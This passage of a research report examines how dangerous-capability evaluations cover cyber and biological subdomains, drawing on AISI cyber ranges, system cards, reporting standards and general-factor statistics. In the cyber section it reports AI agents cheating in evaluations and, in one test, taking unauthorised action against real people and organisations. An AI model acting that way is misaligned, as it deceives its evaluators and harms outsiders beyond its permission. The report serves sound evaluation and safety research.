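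They concluded that the model couldn't enable breakthrough attacks. They also found that existing evaluations focused heavily on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected information gathering, avoiding detection and keeping access to a system. An evaluator who tested only vulnerability exploitation would have found the 6% result but not the 40% result.

A survey by Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, supports the finding about coverage. They sorted research and benchmarks by the same seven stages and judged benchmark coverage and quality to be very limited for four stages, all between preparation and the final goal.

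Evaluators should keep the popular tests and add tests of the neglected stages. Exploitation averaged only 10% of the estimated cost, but part of the work of finding a flaw and learning to use it belongs to the preparation stage, which was the most expensive.

### From isolated skills to whole networks

Google uses a benchmark based on this framework in its own risk evaluations. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version, but solved none of the 13 challenges in the second version from start to finish. The first version left little room to measure further progress and the second was too hard to measure any, so the scores give little indication of how far the model was from solving a whole challenge. Google also retired its other cyber tests because they added little information.

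The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of security challenges. David Slater, a co-founder of the security testing company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company had written off public cyber benchmarks as "useless" by the end of 2025. Slater has an interest in saying this because Armadin sells an alternative, but the published scores support his claim.

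Evaluators increasingly use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must complete an entire attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built two. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model was the first to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tests of isolated skills.

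Long chains make small differences in reliability visible. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, an agent would need a success rate of about 96% per step to finish the chain 30% of the time, and about 98% to finish it 60% of the time. That small difference doubles the chance of finishing, but a test of single steps would need many questions to detect it. Real steps aren't equally hard, and an agent can retry, so this is only a rough guide.

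AISI later received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Both models had nearly perfect results on the isolated tests, even on the six longest tasks. The network seems to separate the models better, but a gap of 6 to 3 in ten attempts each would arise by chance more than a third of the time if they were equally good.

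Tests on whole networks can also create blind spots, because when stages have to be completed in order, an early failure hides how the model would do later on. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure gave almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator can test the later stages directly by starting some attempts partway through.

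Another way is to give hints. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 15 web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities and on eight simulated company networks with 156 computers. GPT-5.5, the best of the six, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. When told more about where to look and what kind of flaw to expect, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. So a lack of information explains part of the low scores, but the model still failed most tasks with the hints.

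These results aren't directly comparable with a completed 32-step attack, though they look much worse. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that models were still improving at that limit. Some of the networks built by Liu, Dai and colleagues contain defences, such as decoy systems that reveal an intruder, and the agents often triggered them. AISI's networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

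A range without active defences doesn't test whether a model can avoid detection, one of the stages that Rodriguez and colleagues thought evaluators neglected. It can therefore appear to cover every stage of an attack while leaving out a skill that a real attack would require. AISI has said it will add active defences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) similarly argues for AI defenders, after finding that agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time in static networks. An AI defender would also improve as models do, which might keep the test difficult for longer.

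### Who decides the stages

Experts wrote the list of stages for the bacterial project. In the cyber project, the researchers took seven stages from a framework that defenders already used, and experts estimated how much each would cost. The cyber stages are easier for an outsider to check because anyone can compare them with other evaluations, as Guo and colleagues did.

Outside review is harder for the bacterial benchmark because Ackerman and colleagues restrict access to the full list of tasks, which they worry could serve as a plan for an attack. The precaution is sensible, but content validity depends on people accepting the chosen universe of content, and most researchers can't inspect this one. They can see that it has nine categories and 117 tasks, but they can't check whether an important task is missing.

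The projects also assumed different actors. Ackerman and colleagues recruited non-experts because they thought a stage might be hard for a novice and trivial for a government. Rodriguez and colleagues asked what each stage would cost a typical specialist at Google. Using the same reference person throughout makes the estimates comparable, but it may miss stages that a specialist could complete at low cost and most people couldn't complete at all. Asking experts to estimate costs for a less skilled attacker as well would show how much the bottlenecks depend on the attacker's skill.

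Neither group of experts is made up of attackers. Ackerman and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody involved had ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases. They add that an attacker may be more motivated than a benchmark designer to find an unusual route. They therefore consider a benchmark insufficient by itself and recommend combining it with exercises in which people try to get dangerous help from a model.

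### What past incidents can and cannot show

The cyber framework has a better factual basis because there are far more cyberattacks than biological attacks to learn from. Its selection of seven attack types draws on real attacks, not just one team's guess about what attackers do.

But the incidents are a biased sample too. The records of AI misuse include an analysis of how known hacking groups used Google's Gemini, which can't cover groups that Google failed to detect. The records also reflect what people tried with the models of the time. If a model was bad at some stage of an attack, attackers had little reason to ask it for help there, so that stage would look unimportant in the records. Weighting techniques by how common they are would then give the least weight to the stages where future improvements in models could matter most.

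A few large incidents can also dominate an average. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated that the final stage of an attack cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without one exceptional case, the SolarWinds attack of 2020.

The bacterial project had fewer incidents to learn from, so it relied more on expert judgement about what an attack would require. That could make it better at including a stage that no past attacker completed. It also makes mistakes harder to notice, because there is little new evidence to contradict the experts. Liu and colleagues, who built the ABC-Bench tests of biology agents, recommend basing threat models on both past attempts and what new technology may make possible.

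### When AI makes a new pathway practical

A list of stages is weakest when AI changes which attacks are possible. Ackerman and colleagues asked for tasks that would remain valid for five years, but their questions don't cover models connected to automated laboratories or specialised biological AI tools. By October 2026, AISI was testing whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from published descriptions. A model might be much better at rebuilding them than its predecessor but score the same on the bacterial benchmark.

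Guo and colleagues made a similar choice in their 2025 survey. They left out attacks on cryptography because they considered them beyond AI's abilities at the time, although they thought AI might help later. That was a reasonable way to limit a survey, but an evaluator who chose tests from its list of attacks would have had none ready when models improved at cryptography. It would be safer to keep a few quick tests for pathways that currently seem impractical, since a sudden rise from zero would be informative even if the tests were imprecise.

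Both designs allow for revision. The bacterial hierarchy lets researchers replace the tasks that a new technology affects and keep the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues plan to update their basket as attacks change. But somebody has to notice the new pathway before revising the list.

Risk thresholds have started to mention novelty. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's critical level for cybersecurity is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company couldn't rule out this level for its upcoming Astra model. Tests for known stages can show that a model has the necessary skills, but not whether it would invent a strategy that the test designers hadn't considered.

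More open tests can help with that. In Liu, Dai and colleagues' evaluation, agents found real vulnerabilities that weren't part of the benchmark, including some that nobody had reported before. A benchmark with a fixed list of answers would not have counted these. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* goes further by giving models real systems with their defences in place and no planted flaws. The designers choose the target, but the model has to work out where to look and how to attack it.

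This freedom makes results harder to score and agents harder to contain. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so evaluators have to check both whether an agent reached its goal and how. In one routine cyber test, AISI's agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Evaluators can't run an equally open test in biology, because letting a model look for its own route to a working weapon would be far more dangerous. Biosecurity evaluators therefore have to rely more on experts' lists of stages, even though they have fewer past incidents to check them against.

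## What developers report about the coverage of their tests

Developers usually release a frontier model with a system card (or model card) that describes how they tested the model and what they concluded. Outsiders have few other ways to learn which subdomains a developer tested.

### What eight developers had published by mid-2025

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined how eight developers tested whether their newest models could help with biological weapons. As of 13 June 2025, they found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek about whether those companies had run such tests. Meta had tested its Llama 4 models but gave almost no details. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published enough detail to compare their tests.

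Benchmarks made up four of Anthropic's ten biological risk evaluations for Claude Opus 4 (40%), two of OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini (50%), and four of Google DeepMind's five for Gemini 2.5 Pro (80%). These counts are small, and the percentages depend on what counts as one evaluation. Ho and Berg treated four sections of LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2, as a single benchmark. Counting the sections separately would raise Anthropic's share to 7 of 13, or 54%. The shares are also a poor guide to coverage, since OpenAI had a higher share than Anthropic but half as many benchmarks.

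The most common benchmarks were the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of LAB-Bench, and parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The last two were largely saturated, meaning the best models scored close to the maximum. A saturated test can't reveal a narrow strength, because the model does well on everything in it.

The best score on the virology test was 43.8%, which left room for improvement but was about twice the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged. Anthropic had called the test saturated because its model beat the experts, but Ho and Berg thought that label was probably wrong. The test can still show which model is ahead, but models' scores are now too high to suggest low risk. Ho and Berg argue that low scores on these benchmarks are good evidence of low risk, while high scores are ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of the real work.

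Ho and Berg found the other kinds of evaluation harder to judge. In one Anthropic trial, people planned a task with or without the model, and the level of concern was five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the level of concern would be 125%, and Anthropic didn't explain in the card whether such a score was possible. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't published a clear threshold for any individual evaluation. Ho and Berg accept that developers have to keep some details secret, but the range of possible scores hardly needs to be.

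The evaluations also didn't cover manual skills that people learn only through practice or access to a well-equipped laboratory, both of which sceptics consider major obstacles. Ho and Berg suspect that sceptics overstate at least the first obstacle. They concluded that the published tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was right to take precautions because it couldn't rule this out.

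### Anthropic's tests in 2026

Anthropic has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the tests relevant to each threshold. These are the automated results for CB-1.

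| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Level that Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.81 | Above 0.80 |
| Second long virology task | 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| DNA synthesis screening | All criteria met for 1 of 10 targets | All criteria met for all 10 targets |

Every test in the table is about viruses, so none of these scores would show a narrow strength in bacteria or toxins. The virology test covers a whole field but has only one average score per model. Anthropic plans to drop the screening test because its automatic grading may reject valid answers and accept ones that wouldn't work.

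Which of two models scores higher can depend on the version of the test. Anthropic recently updated its set-up for the virology test. Claude Mythos 5 scores higher than Claude Opus 5 on the new version (0.59 to 0.55) but lower on the old one (0.56 to 0.59). Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and the same caution applies to similarly small differences between cards from different months.

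None of the automated tests for either threshold covers chemistry. The card lists its organic chemistry benchmark under general capabilities, not risks. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on specialists who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. If they explored different parts of chemistry, the model may be much weaker in some parts than in others. They may also have differed in how strictly they rated or how well they prompted. The biologists' median rating was 2.

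The test results had little effect on the CB-1 decision. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether a model crosses this threshold, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it, as it did with less capable models. It decided the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold because of specific weaknesses, including a lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would notice.

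This resembles what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, in which a developer argues that risk is low because the model can't remove a specific obstacle. The argument depends on good evidence that the model has this weakness. In one exercise, five teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two teams with relevant specialists from the three without, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the model can replace some specialist knowledge.

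Anthropic repeated this kind of exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November, with other subjects, and again decided that the model didn't reach CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked what result would have changed it. Without an answer, readers can't tell whether a narrow strength in one subject would have been enough.

The September card reports cyber results separately from these thresholds. It names four capability tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Judging by their names, all four seem to involve finding or exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluators already concentrated on this part of an attack. Anthropic used its cyber findings to decide how cautious the model's safeguards should be.

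### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, groups biological tests by whether they inform the High or the Critical tier and lists others as "additional informational assessments", so readers can tell which tests count towards a decision. The chapter covers biological and chemical capabilities, but the headings for both tiers mention only biological ones. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity.

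OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) has separate headings for eight tests in the biological and chemical category. Four cover laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, virology and general knowledge of biological risks, and the other four cover more specialised biological predictions. A medicinal chemistry test appears under beneficial capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both place a chemistry test outside the part of the card that deals with risk, although such a test could reveal a narrow strength relevant to risk.

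Some of OpenAI's newer tests cover several subjects. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which models develop prediction methods in five areas, from enzyme function to gene regulation. OpenAI grades a method's accuracy separately from its novelty, so a model doesn't get credit for novelty by applying known methods well. In another test, models predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. This test uses only 21 unpublished results, from seven academics, which is too small a set to cover much of biology.

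OpenAI based its August warning about Astra's cybersecurity risk on internal evaluations and expert assessments. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting copies of it and monitoring its activity, including inside the company. A high level in this one category was enough to require stronger safeguards, whatever the model's level in the others.

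Google's 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro separated its cyber challenges by difficulty and version rather than by subdomain. The report is too old to show how Google tests its current models.

### Sorting tests by method and domain

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a classification that could make cards like these easier to compare. It sorts biological evaluations into benchmarks and two methods that usually involve people:

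- Red-team exercises have people, usually experts, probe the model for harmful abilities and adapt as they go.
- Controlled studies compare people who use the model with people who use other resources, such as a search engine.

The Forum also sorts evaluations by domain: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, knowledge specific to biological threats, and the ability to automate parts of the work. It divides threat-specific knowledge into six broad stages, from the initial idea to increasing an attack's effects. Tests of safeguards can fall into any domain.

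The distinction between methods matters because only a controlled study measures how much the model adds to what people can already do. Separating the domains also keeps readers from treating a good score on textbook biology as evidence of practical ability.

But the classification can't show every gap. A developer could run a benchmark, a red-team exercise and a controlled study, all on viruses, and fill three places in the scheme without testing anything about bacteria. Evaluators would need to add the subject as a third dimension to show this gap.

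The Forum's list of 18 public sources from 2023 and 2024 also gives only the method of each, not the domains the evaluations covered. Twelve used benchmarks, six used red-teaming and six used controlled studies, with some using more than one. The Forum planned to map specific threats onto the classification next, to find what existing evaluations miss.

### What a reporting standard would reveal

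In August 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposed 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Researchers from several organisations developed them with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

The criteria fall into six groups. Developers should explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model scored, how people scored, and what they concluded. Several criteria would help a reader judge coverage. For each test, a developer should name the type of actor and the ability of concern, state the number of questions, and give at least one example with sensitive parts removed. A developer that used only some of a test's questions should explain how it chose them.

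An invented example in the standard shows how useful such details can be. A developer decides in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability. It also discloses that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most misuse wouldn't involve. A reader can then calculate that a model scoring 60% overall could have scored anywhere from about 43% on the other questions, if it got all the less relevant ones right ((0.60 − 0.30) / 0.70), to about 86%, if it got them all wrong (0.60 / 0.70). A model just under the cut-off could therefore be strong on the more relevant questions, and the reader would know to ask for separate scores.

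But the checklist doesn't require those separate scores. A developer can meet the performance criterion with a statistic such as the mean or maximum. The standard also assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a test with very poor coverage.

The information must also be in the report itself. Anthropic's September card refers readers to earlier cards for detailed descriptions of its automated virology tests, so those descriptions wouldn't count. The card does state the score that Anthropic considers notable for each of those tests, as the standard recommends. Under the criteria, developers should also say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, which is similar to what Mowshowitz asked about CB-2.

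Developers also publish evaluations to meet legal and voluntary commitments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice among the commitments that involve testing for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic uses outside evaluators as part of its compliance framework for the Code and for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A requirement to assess a broad category such as chemical and biological risk wouldn't by itself ensure good coverage, because a developer could assess the whole category using only tests on viruses.

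### Whether to publish scores by subdomain

Outsiders need scores by subdomain to check whether an average hides a narrow strength. They also have reason not to rely on a developer's word. Ho and Berg point out that a developer might test or report too little, because finding a dangerous ability means extra safeguards and delays.

The main objection to a detailed capability profile is that an attacker could use it to decide which model to use for each stage and where to look for other help. The risk grows as the subdomains get narrower, because an attacker would learn little from a score for "virology" but could use a score for one difficult step to choose a model for it.

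Developers already publish some of this information in words. Anthropic's card describes Mythos 5.1 as very strong at high-level planning and logistics and weak at producing new ideas. Publishing numbers for equally broad areas would probably add little danger and would let readers check the description.

Another objection is that developers could train to the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites cases in which companies tested several versions of a model to find one that did well on a particular benchmark, and warns that something similar could happen with safety tests. In a risk evaluation, developers would be tempted to aim for a low score. WMDP is meant partly for research on making models "unlearn" hazardous information. If a developer used the same questions for unlearning and for testing, the score could fall while the model kept related knowledge that the questions didn't cover.

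This is a stronger reason to keep questions secret than to keep scores secret. A developer can't train on a subdomain score, though it could focus on the subdomains that outsiders watch. Keeping the questions private and replacing them from time to time would reduce the problem.

Several compromises already exist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a developer leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. The statement could confirm that a test covers certain subdomains without describing the questions. Anthropic took a related approach with its *Risk Report* (2026), publishing a redacted version with a section on the scope of the redactions.

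Outside evaluators can also get confidential access to a model. SecureBio received versions of GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before release, including one without biological safeguards, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Such access lets someone other than the developer choose the tests, but it leaves limited time for broad coverage, and readers still have to trust an organisation whose full evidence they may not see.

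Developers could also publish the number of questions in each broad subdomain while keeping the scores confidential. Readers would see which subjects a test leaves out or barely touches, and attackers wouldn't learn where the model does well. Readers still couldn't see a narrow strength hidden by an average, so an independent body would have to check the scores.

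## How the cases compare, and how to choose subdomains

The table compares some of the clearest gaps in the chemistry, protein, code, biology and cybersecurity results.

| Case | Gap | Likely cause | Did it narrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing molecular structures, 2025 models | Weakness | Test format, plus a real weakness | Partly, with clearer notation and with newer models |
| Predicting whether a reaction works | Weakness | Scarce public data | Hardly, over one round of new models |
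| GPT-5 on thermal adaptation of proteins | Possible weakness | Too few questions | Unknown |
| ESM2 on viral proteins | Weakness | Partly scarce data | Most other protein systems didn't have it |
| GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck | Weakness | Elicitation, scarce data and a hard language | Yes, from 2.5% to 98.8% with a workspace |
| Gleam and MoonBit | Weakness | Scarce data | Partly, after further training |
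| Biology databases | Weakness | Elicitation | Partly, from 3.1% to 27.6% with an agent system |
| Cloning design | Possible weakness | Too few questions | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash at avoiding detection | Possible strength | Test format and too few questions | Unknown |

Better notation or tools often narrowed a gap without any change to the model. Scarce data seems to cause more lasting gaps, though further training or a different model can reduce them. Some apparent gaps may not have been real, because the test had too few questions.

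Narrow strengths may not be rare, even though almost every row describes a weakness. Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. People also have less reason to break down a high score than a low one.

### Does one general ability predict the rest?

Testing every subdomain separately would be expensive, and there is a good argument that most of it is unnecessary, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. An evaluator could therefore measure general ability once and predict the rest. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

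Principal component analysis turns many such correlations into one number. Researchers list models in rows and benchmarks in columns, and rescale each column to have the same spread. They then look for the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most between models. This sum is the first component, and its share of the total variance shows how well one number can stand in for all the scores. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, then

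share = r + (1 − r)/K

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks. For that correlation, the formula predicts that the first component will account for 81% of the variance, close to the actual 79.4%. A large first component therefore shows little more than that the benchmarks correlate. Factor analysis, a related method, analyzes only the variance the benchmarks share.

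Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong general factor, although a statistical model with only that factor didn't fit the data well. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *ADELE technical blog* attributes this disagreement partly to sets of tests that don't cover all the relevant abilities, and factor analysis can't find an ability that none of the tests measures.

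Later results mostly favour one dominant factor, as in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found signs of five factors in a public leaderboard's raw scores. But according to Zhu, a single factor could account for 72% of the variance shared by the benchmarks in Kearns's data.

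| Analysis | Data | Share of the largest factor | Number of factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 65.6% | One strong, one weaker |
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 33% | Three |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half | One, plus a borderline second |
| Kearns | Open LLM Leaderboard | 72% of shared variance | Up to five |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | One |
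| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | One |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | The WILD dataset | Almost 70% | Up to three |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% | One |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different methods and benchmarks. Still, in seven of the eight, one factor accounts for about half or more of the variance.

Release dates explain part of this. Newer models are better than much older ones at almost everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to measure this drop precisely, and the 95% interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about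 33.

The general factor may also be weaker among recent models. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. But the later group had only four models, so this is weak evidence.

A more basic problem is that most of these studies analyse whole benchmarks. A benchmark score is already an average over subdomains, so it may hide a gap in one of them. Narrower tests sometimes correlate much less, as thermal adaptation and optimal pH did with the other protein tasks, though those two tasks had few questions.

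Zhu also left out one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other 11. For four benchmarks of economically useful work, a simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation between models, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors did better than the average with the linear methods that fitted best, but worse with methods that use decision trees. So there is some evidence of structure beyond general ability, but it adds little to the predictions.

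Even at 77%, predictions were typically off by 0.47 standard deviations. That would be about 7 points on a test where models' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points.

Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for why benchmark scores correlate. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them. Scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a general score would be a worse guide to an untested subdomain in the contingent world, because developers may have put a lot of work into that subdomain or none.

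Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it, mostly versions of Claude, were relatively good at agent tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents, but Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence, and the component was only borderline significant.

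The argument for relying on general ability is strongest for broad hazardous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports a correlation of −87.5% between general capability and the biosecurity score on WMDP. The correlation is negative only because the study reversed the scoring, giving models with more hazardous knowledge lower scores. For models of that period, a model's general score would have predicted its biosecurity score well.

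Safety behaviour seems harder to predict. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between agent-safety benchmarks across 18 models. But this does little to counter the general-ability objection, because how safely an agent behaves is a different question from what it can do.

### Why a total correlates with its own parts

A risk score can also correlate with an overall score simply because the overall score includes it. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to simulated users in mental health conversations, including users at risk of self-harm or domestic violence. The benchmark is about protecting users rather than misuse, but it also has an overall score and a separate risk score.

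The researchers ran 33 models in 125 configurations, which differed in their instructions and reasoning settings. The overall score covers seven dimensions, including empathy, psychological knowledge and respect for the user's autonomy. The combined-risk score covers two of the seven, clinical judgement and risk exploration (how well the model finds out more about a possible danger). A high combined-risk score means the model handles risk well. The two scores had a correlation of 0.883.

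That looks like evidence that the risk score adds little. But suppose that seven dimensions are completely unrelated and vary equally, that the total is their sum, and that the risk score is the sum of two of them. The correlation between the total and the risk score would be

√(2/7) ≈ 0.53

Now suppose that one of the two risk dimensions has four times the standard deviation of each of the others. Its variance is then 16 times as large, and the correlation becomes

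√[(16 + 1)/(16 + 6)] = √(17/22) ≈ 0.88

K-Bench resembles this case. Scores on risk exploration had a range of 71 points, compared with 4 to 25 points for each of the other six dimensions. A correlation of about 0.88 could therefore arise even if the two risk dimensions were unrelated to the other five. They are probably related, since weak models tend to be weak at many things, but the published correlation can't show how closely.

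Test designers' standard way to avoid this problem is to leave an item out of the total when they check how well it agrees with that total, as *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* recommends. For K-Bench, this would mean correlating the risk score with only the other five dimensions. The same caution applies to Epoch AI's general index, which has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks that go into it. Epoch AI notes that this correlation is expected.

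Vowels and colleagues recommend reporting both the overall score and the risk score, despite the correlation between them, and point out that some configurations ranked very differently on the two. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for example, ranked 91st overall but 41st on risk in one configuration. In another, it had almost the same overall score as Llama 4 Maverick (95.03 vs. 94.95) but a much higher risk score (90.18 vs. 81.25).

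### How exceptions survive a high correlation

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduced BenchHub, a system that sorts the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and cultural setting. The researchers tested 15 open models and compared every pair. In 31 of the 105 pairs (29.5%), the better model in science was the worse one in the category "Art & Sports".

This is compatible with a strong general factor. If scores in two areas follow a bell-shaped distribution and have a correlation of r, the expected share of pairs that change order is

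1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

Correlations that sound high still leave many pairs in a different order. The share is 29.5% at a correlation of 0.6, about 24% at 0.73, and about 16% at 0.883.

The 29.5% probably overstates how often the models' real abilities differ in this way. Some models had similar scores, so random error could have reversed their order. BenchHub's six broad subject areas also allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and this one may be more extreme than most. None of the models was at the frontier.

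Among pairs of models whose overall scores were no more than 5 points apart, the median overall difference was 1.24 points, but the median of the pairs' average differences by subject was 4.70 points. Part of the difference by subject is random error too.

Comparisons across many models are even less informative about one unusual model. Imagine 61 models with general scores of 20%, 21% and so on up to 80%. In some narrow subdomain, 60 of them score exactly the same as they do in general. The other has a general score of 40% but scores 95% in the subdomain, like Model A in the opening section. The correlation between general and subdomain scores across all 61 models is still 0.93. An evaluator who saw only that number might skip the subdomain and miss that model's unusual strength.

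A strong general factor doesn't rule out large exceptions, as a bifactor model illustrates. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes this model as splitting each result into a general factor and a separate factor for the particular benchmark. Suppose the general factor accounts for 81% of the variance in a benchmark's scores. The specific factor accounts for the other 19%, so its standard deviation is √0.19, or about 0.44, times that of the whole score. An AI model that is two standard deviations above average on the specific factor will then score about 0.87 standard deviations higher than its general ability predicts. *AI Cartography* notes that such a strict separation between the factors is probably unrealistic.

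General scores are still useful for deciding which models to test closely and for noticing unusual results. Epoch AI publishes curves that show the expected score on each benchmark for a model with a given general score. A result far above the curve may indicate a narrow strength. But evaluators can only see this in subdomains that somebody has tested, so the choice of subdomains matters.

### Five ways to choose

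| Starting point | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threat pathways | New routes to harm, and stages the experts overlook | Specialists' time, and limits on outside review |
| Expert classifications | Differences within a category | Agreeing on categories and labelling questions |
| Frequency of use | Rare tasks, however serious | Collecting representative records of use |
| Available data | Subjects with little public data | Low, apart from checks for questions seen in training |
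| Automatic searches | Abilities that neither the questions nor the model represent | Access to a model's internals, and people to interpret the results |

Subdomains chosen from threat pathways are the most clearly connected to risk, because evaluators start with a harm and work out what an actor would need to cause it. This approach also requires the most judgement, which outsiders can't always check. For example, the bacterial benchmark's list of tasks is restricted.

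Expert classifications are easier to publish and reuse. BenchHub, for example, divides its six subject areas into 64 smaller categories, and anyone can check whether a benchmark covers them. But experts classifying knowledge in general have no reason to separate two tasks just because they belong to different stages of an attack.

Scoring by expert categories can take a lot of work. For K-Bench, a panel of ten people met about every two weeks while developing 47 scoring components. Six clinicians then rated 151 conversations, with at least three ratings of each, and filled in 51,146 entries. The researchers used these ratings to check an automatic grader, which agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of the items they compared. They could then use the grader to score new models with much less work. An evaluator in a field with few specialists would find the initial work much harder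 to arrange.

Choosing tasks by how often people do them suits a developer who wants to know whether a model is useful. But estimates of typical use differ. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions on Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, and more than half of those in MixEval, a benchmark designed to match real users' queries.

Rare tasks are a bigger problem for risk evaluation. If one request in 10,000 concerns a certain task, a random sample of 1,000 requests has less than a 10% chance of including it. Choosing databases by popularity, as LABBench2 does, can also miss rare tasks. A larger sample would help, but most of the extra requests would be about common tasks.

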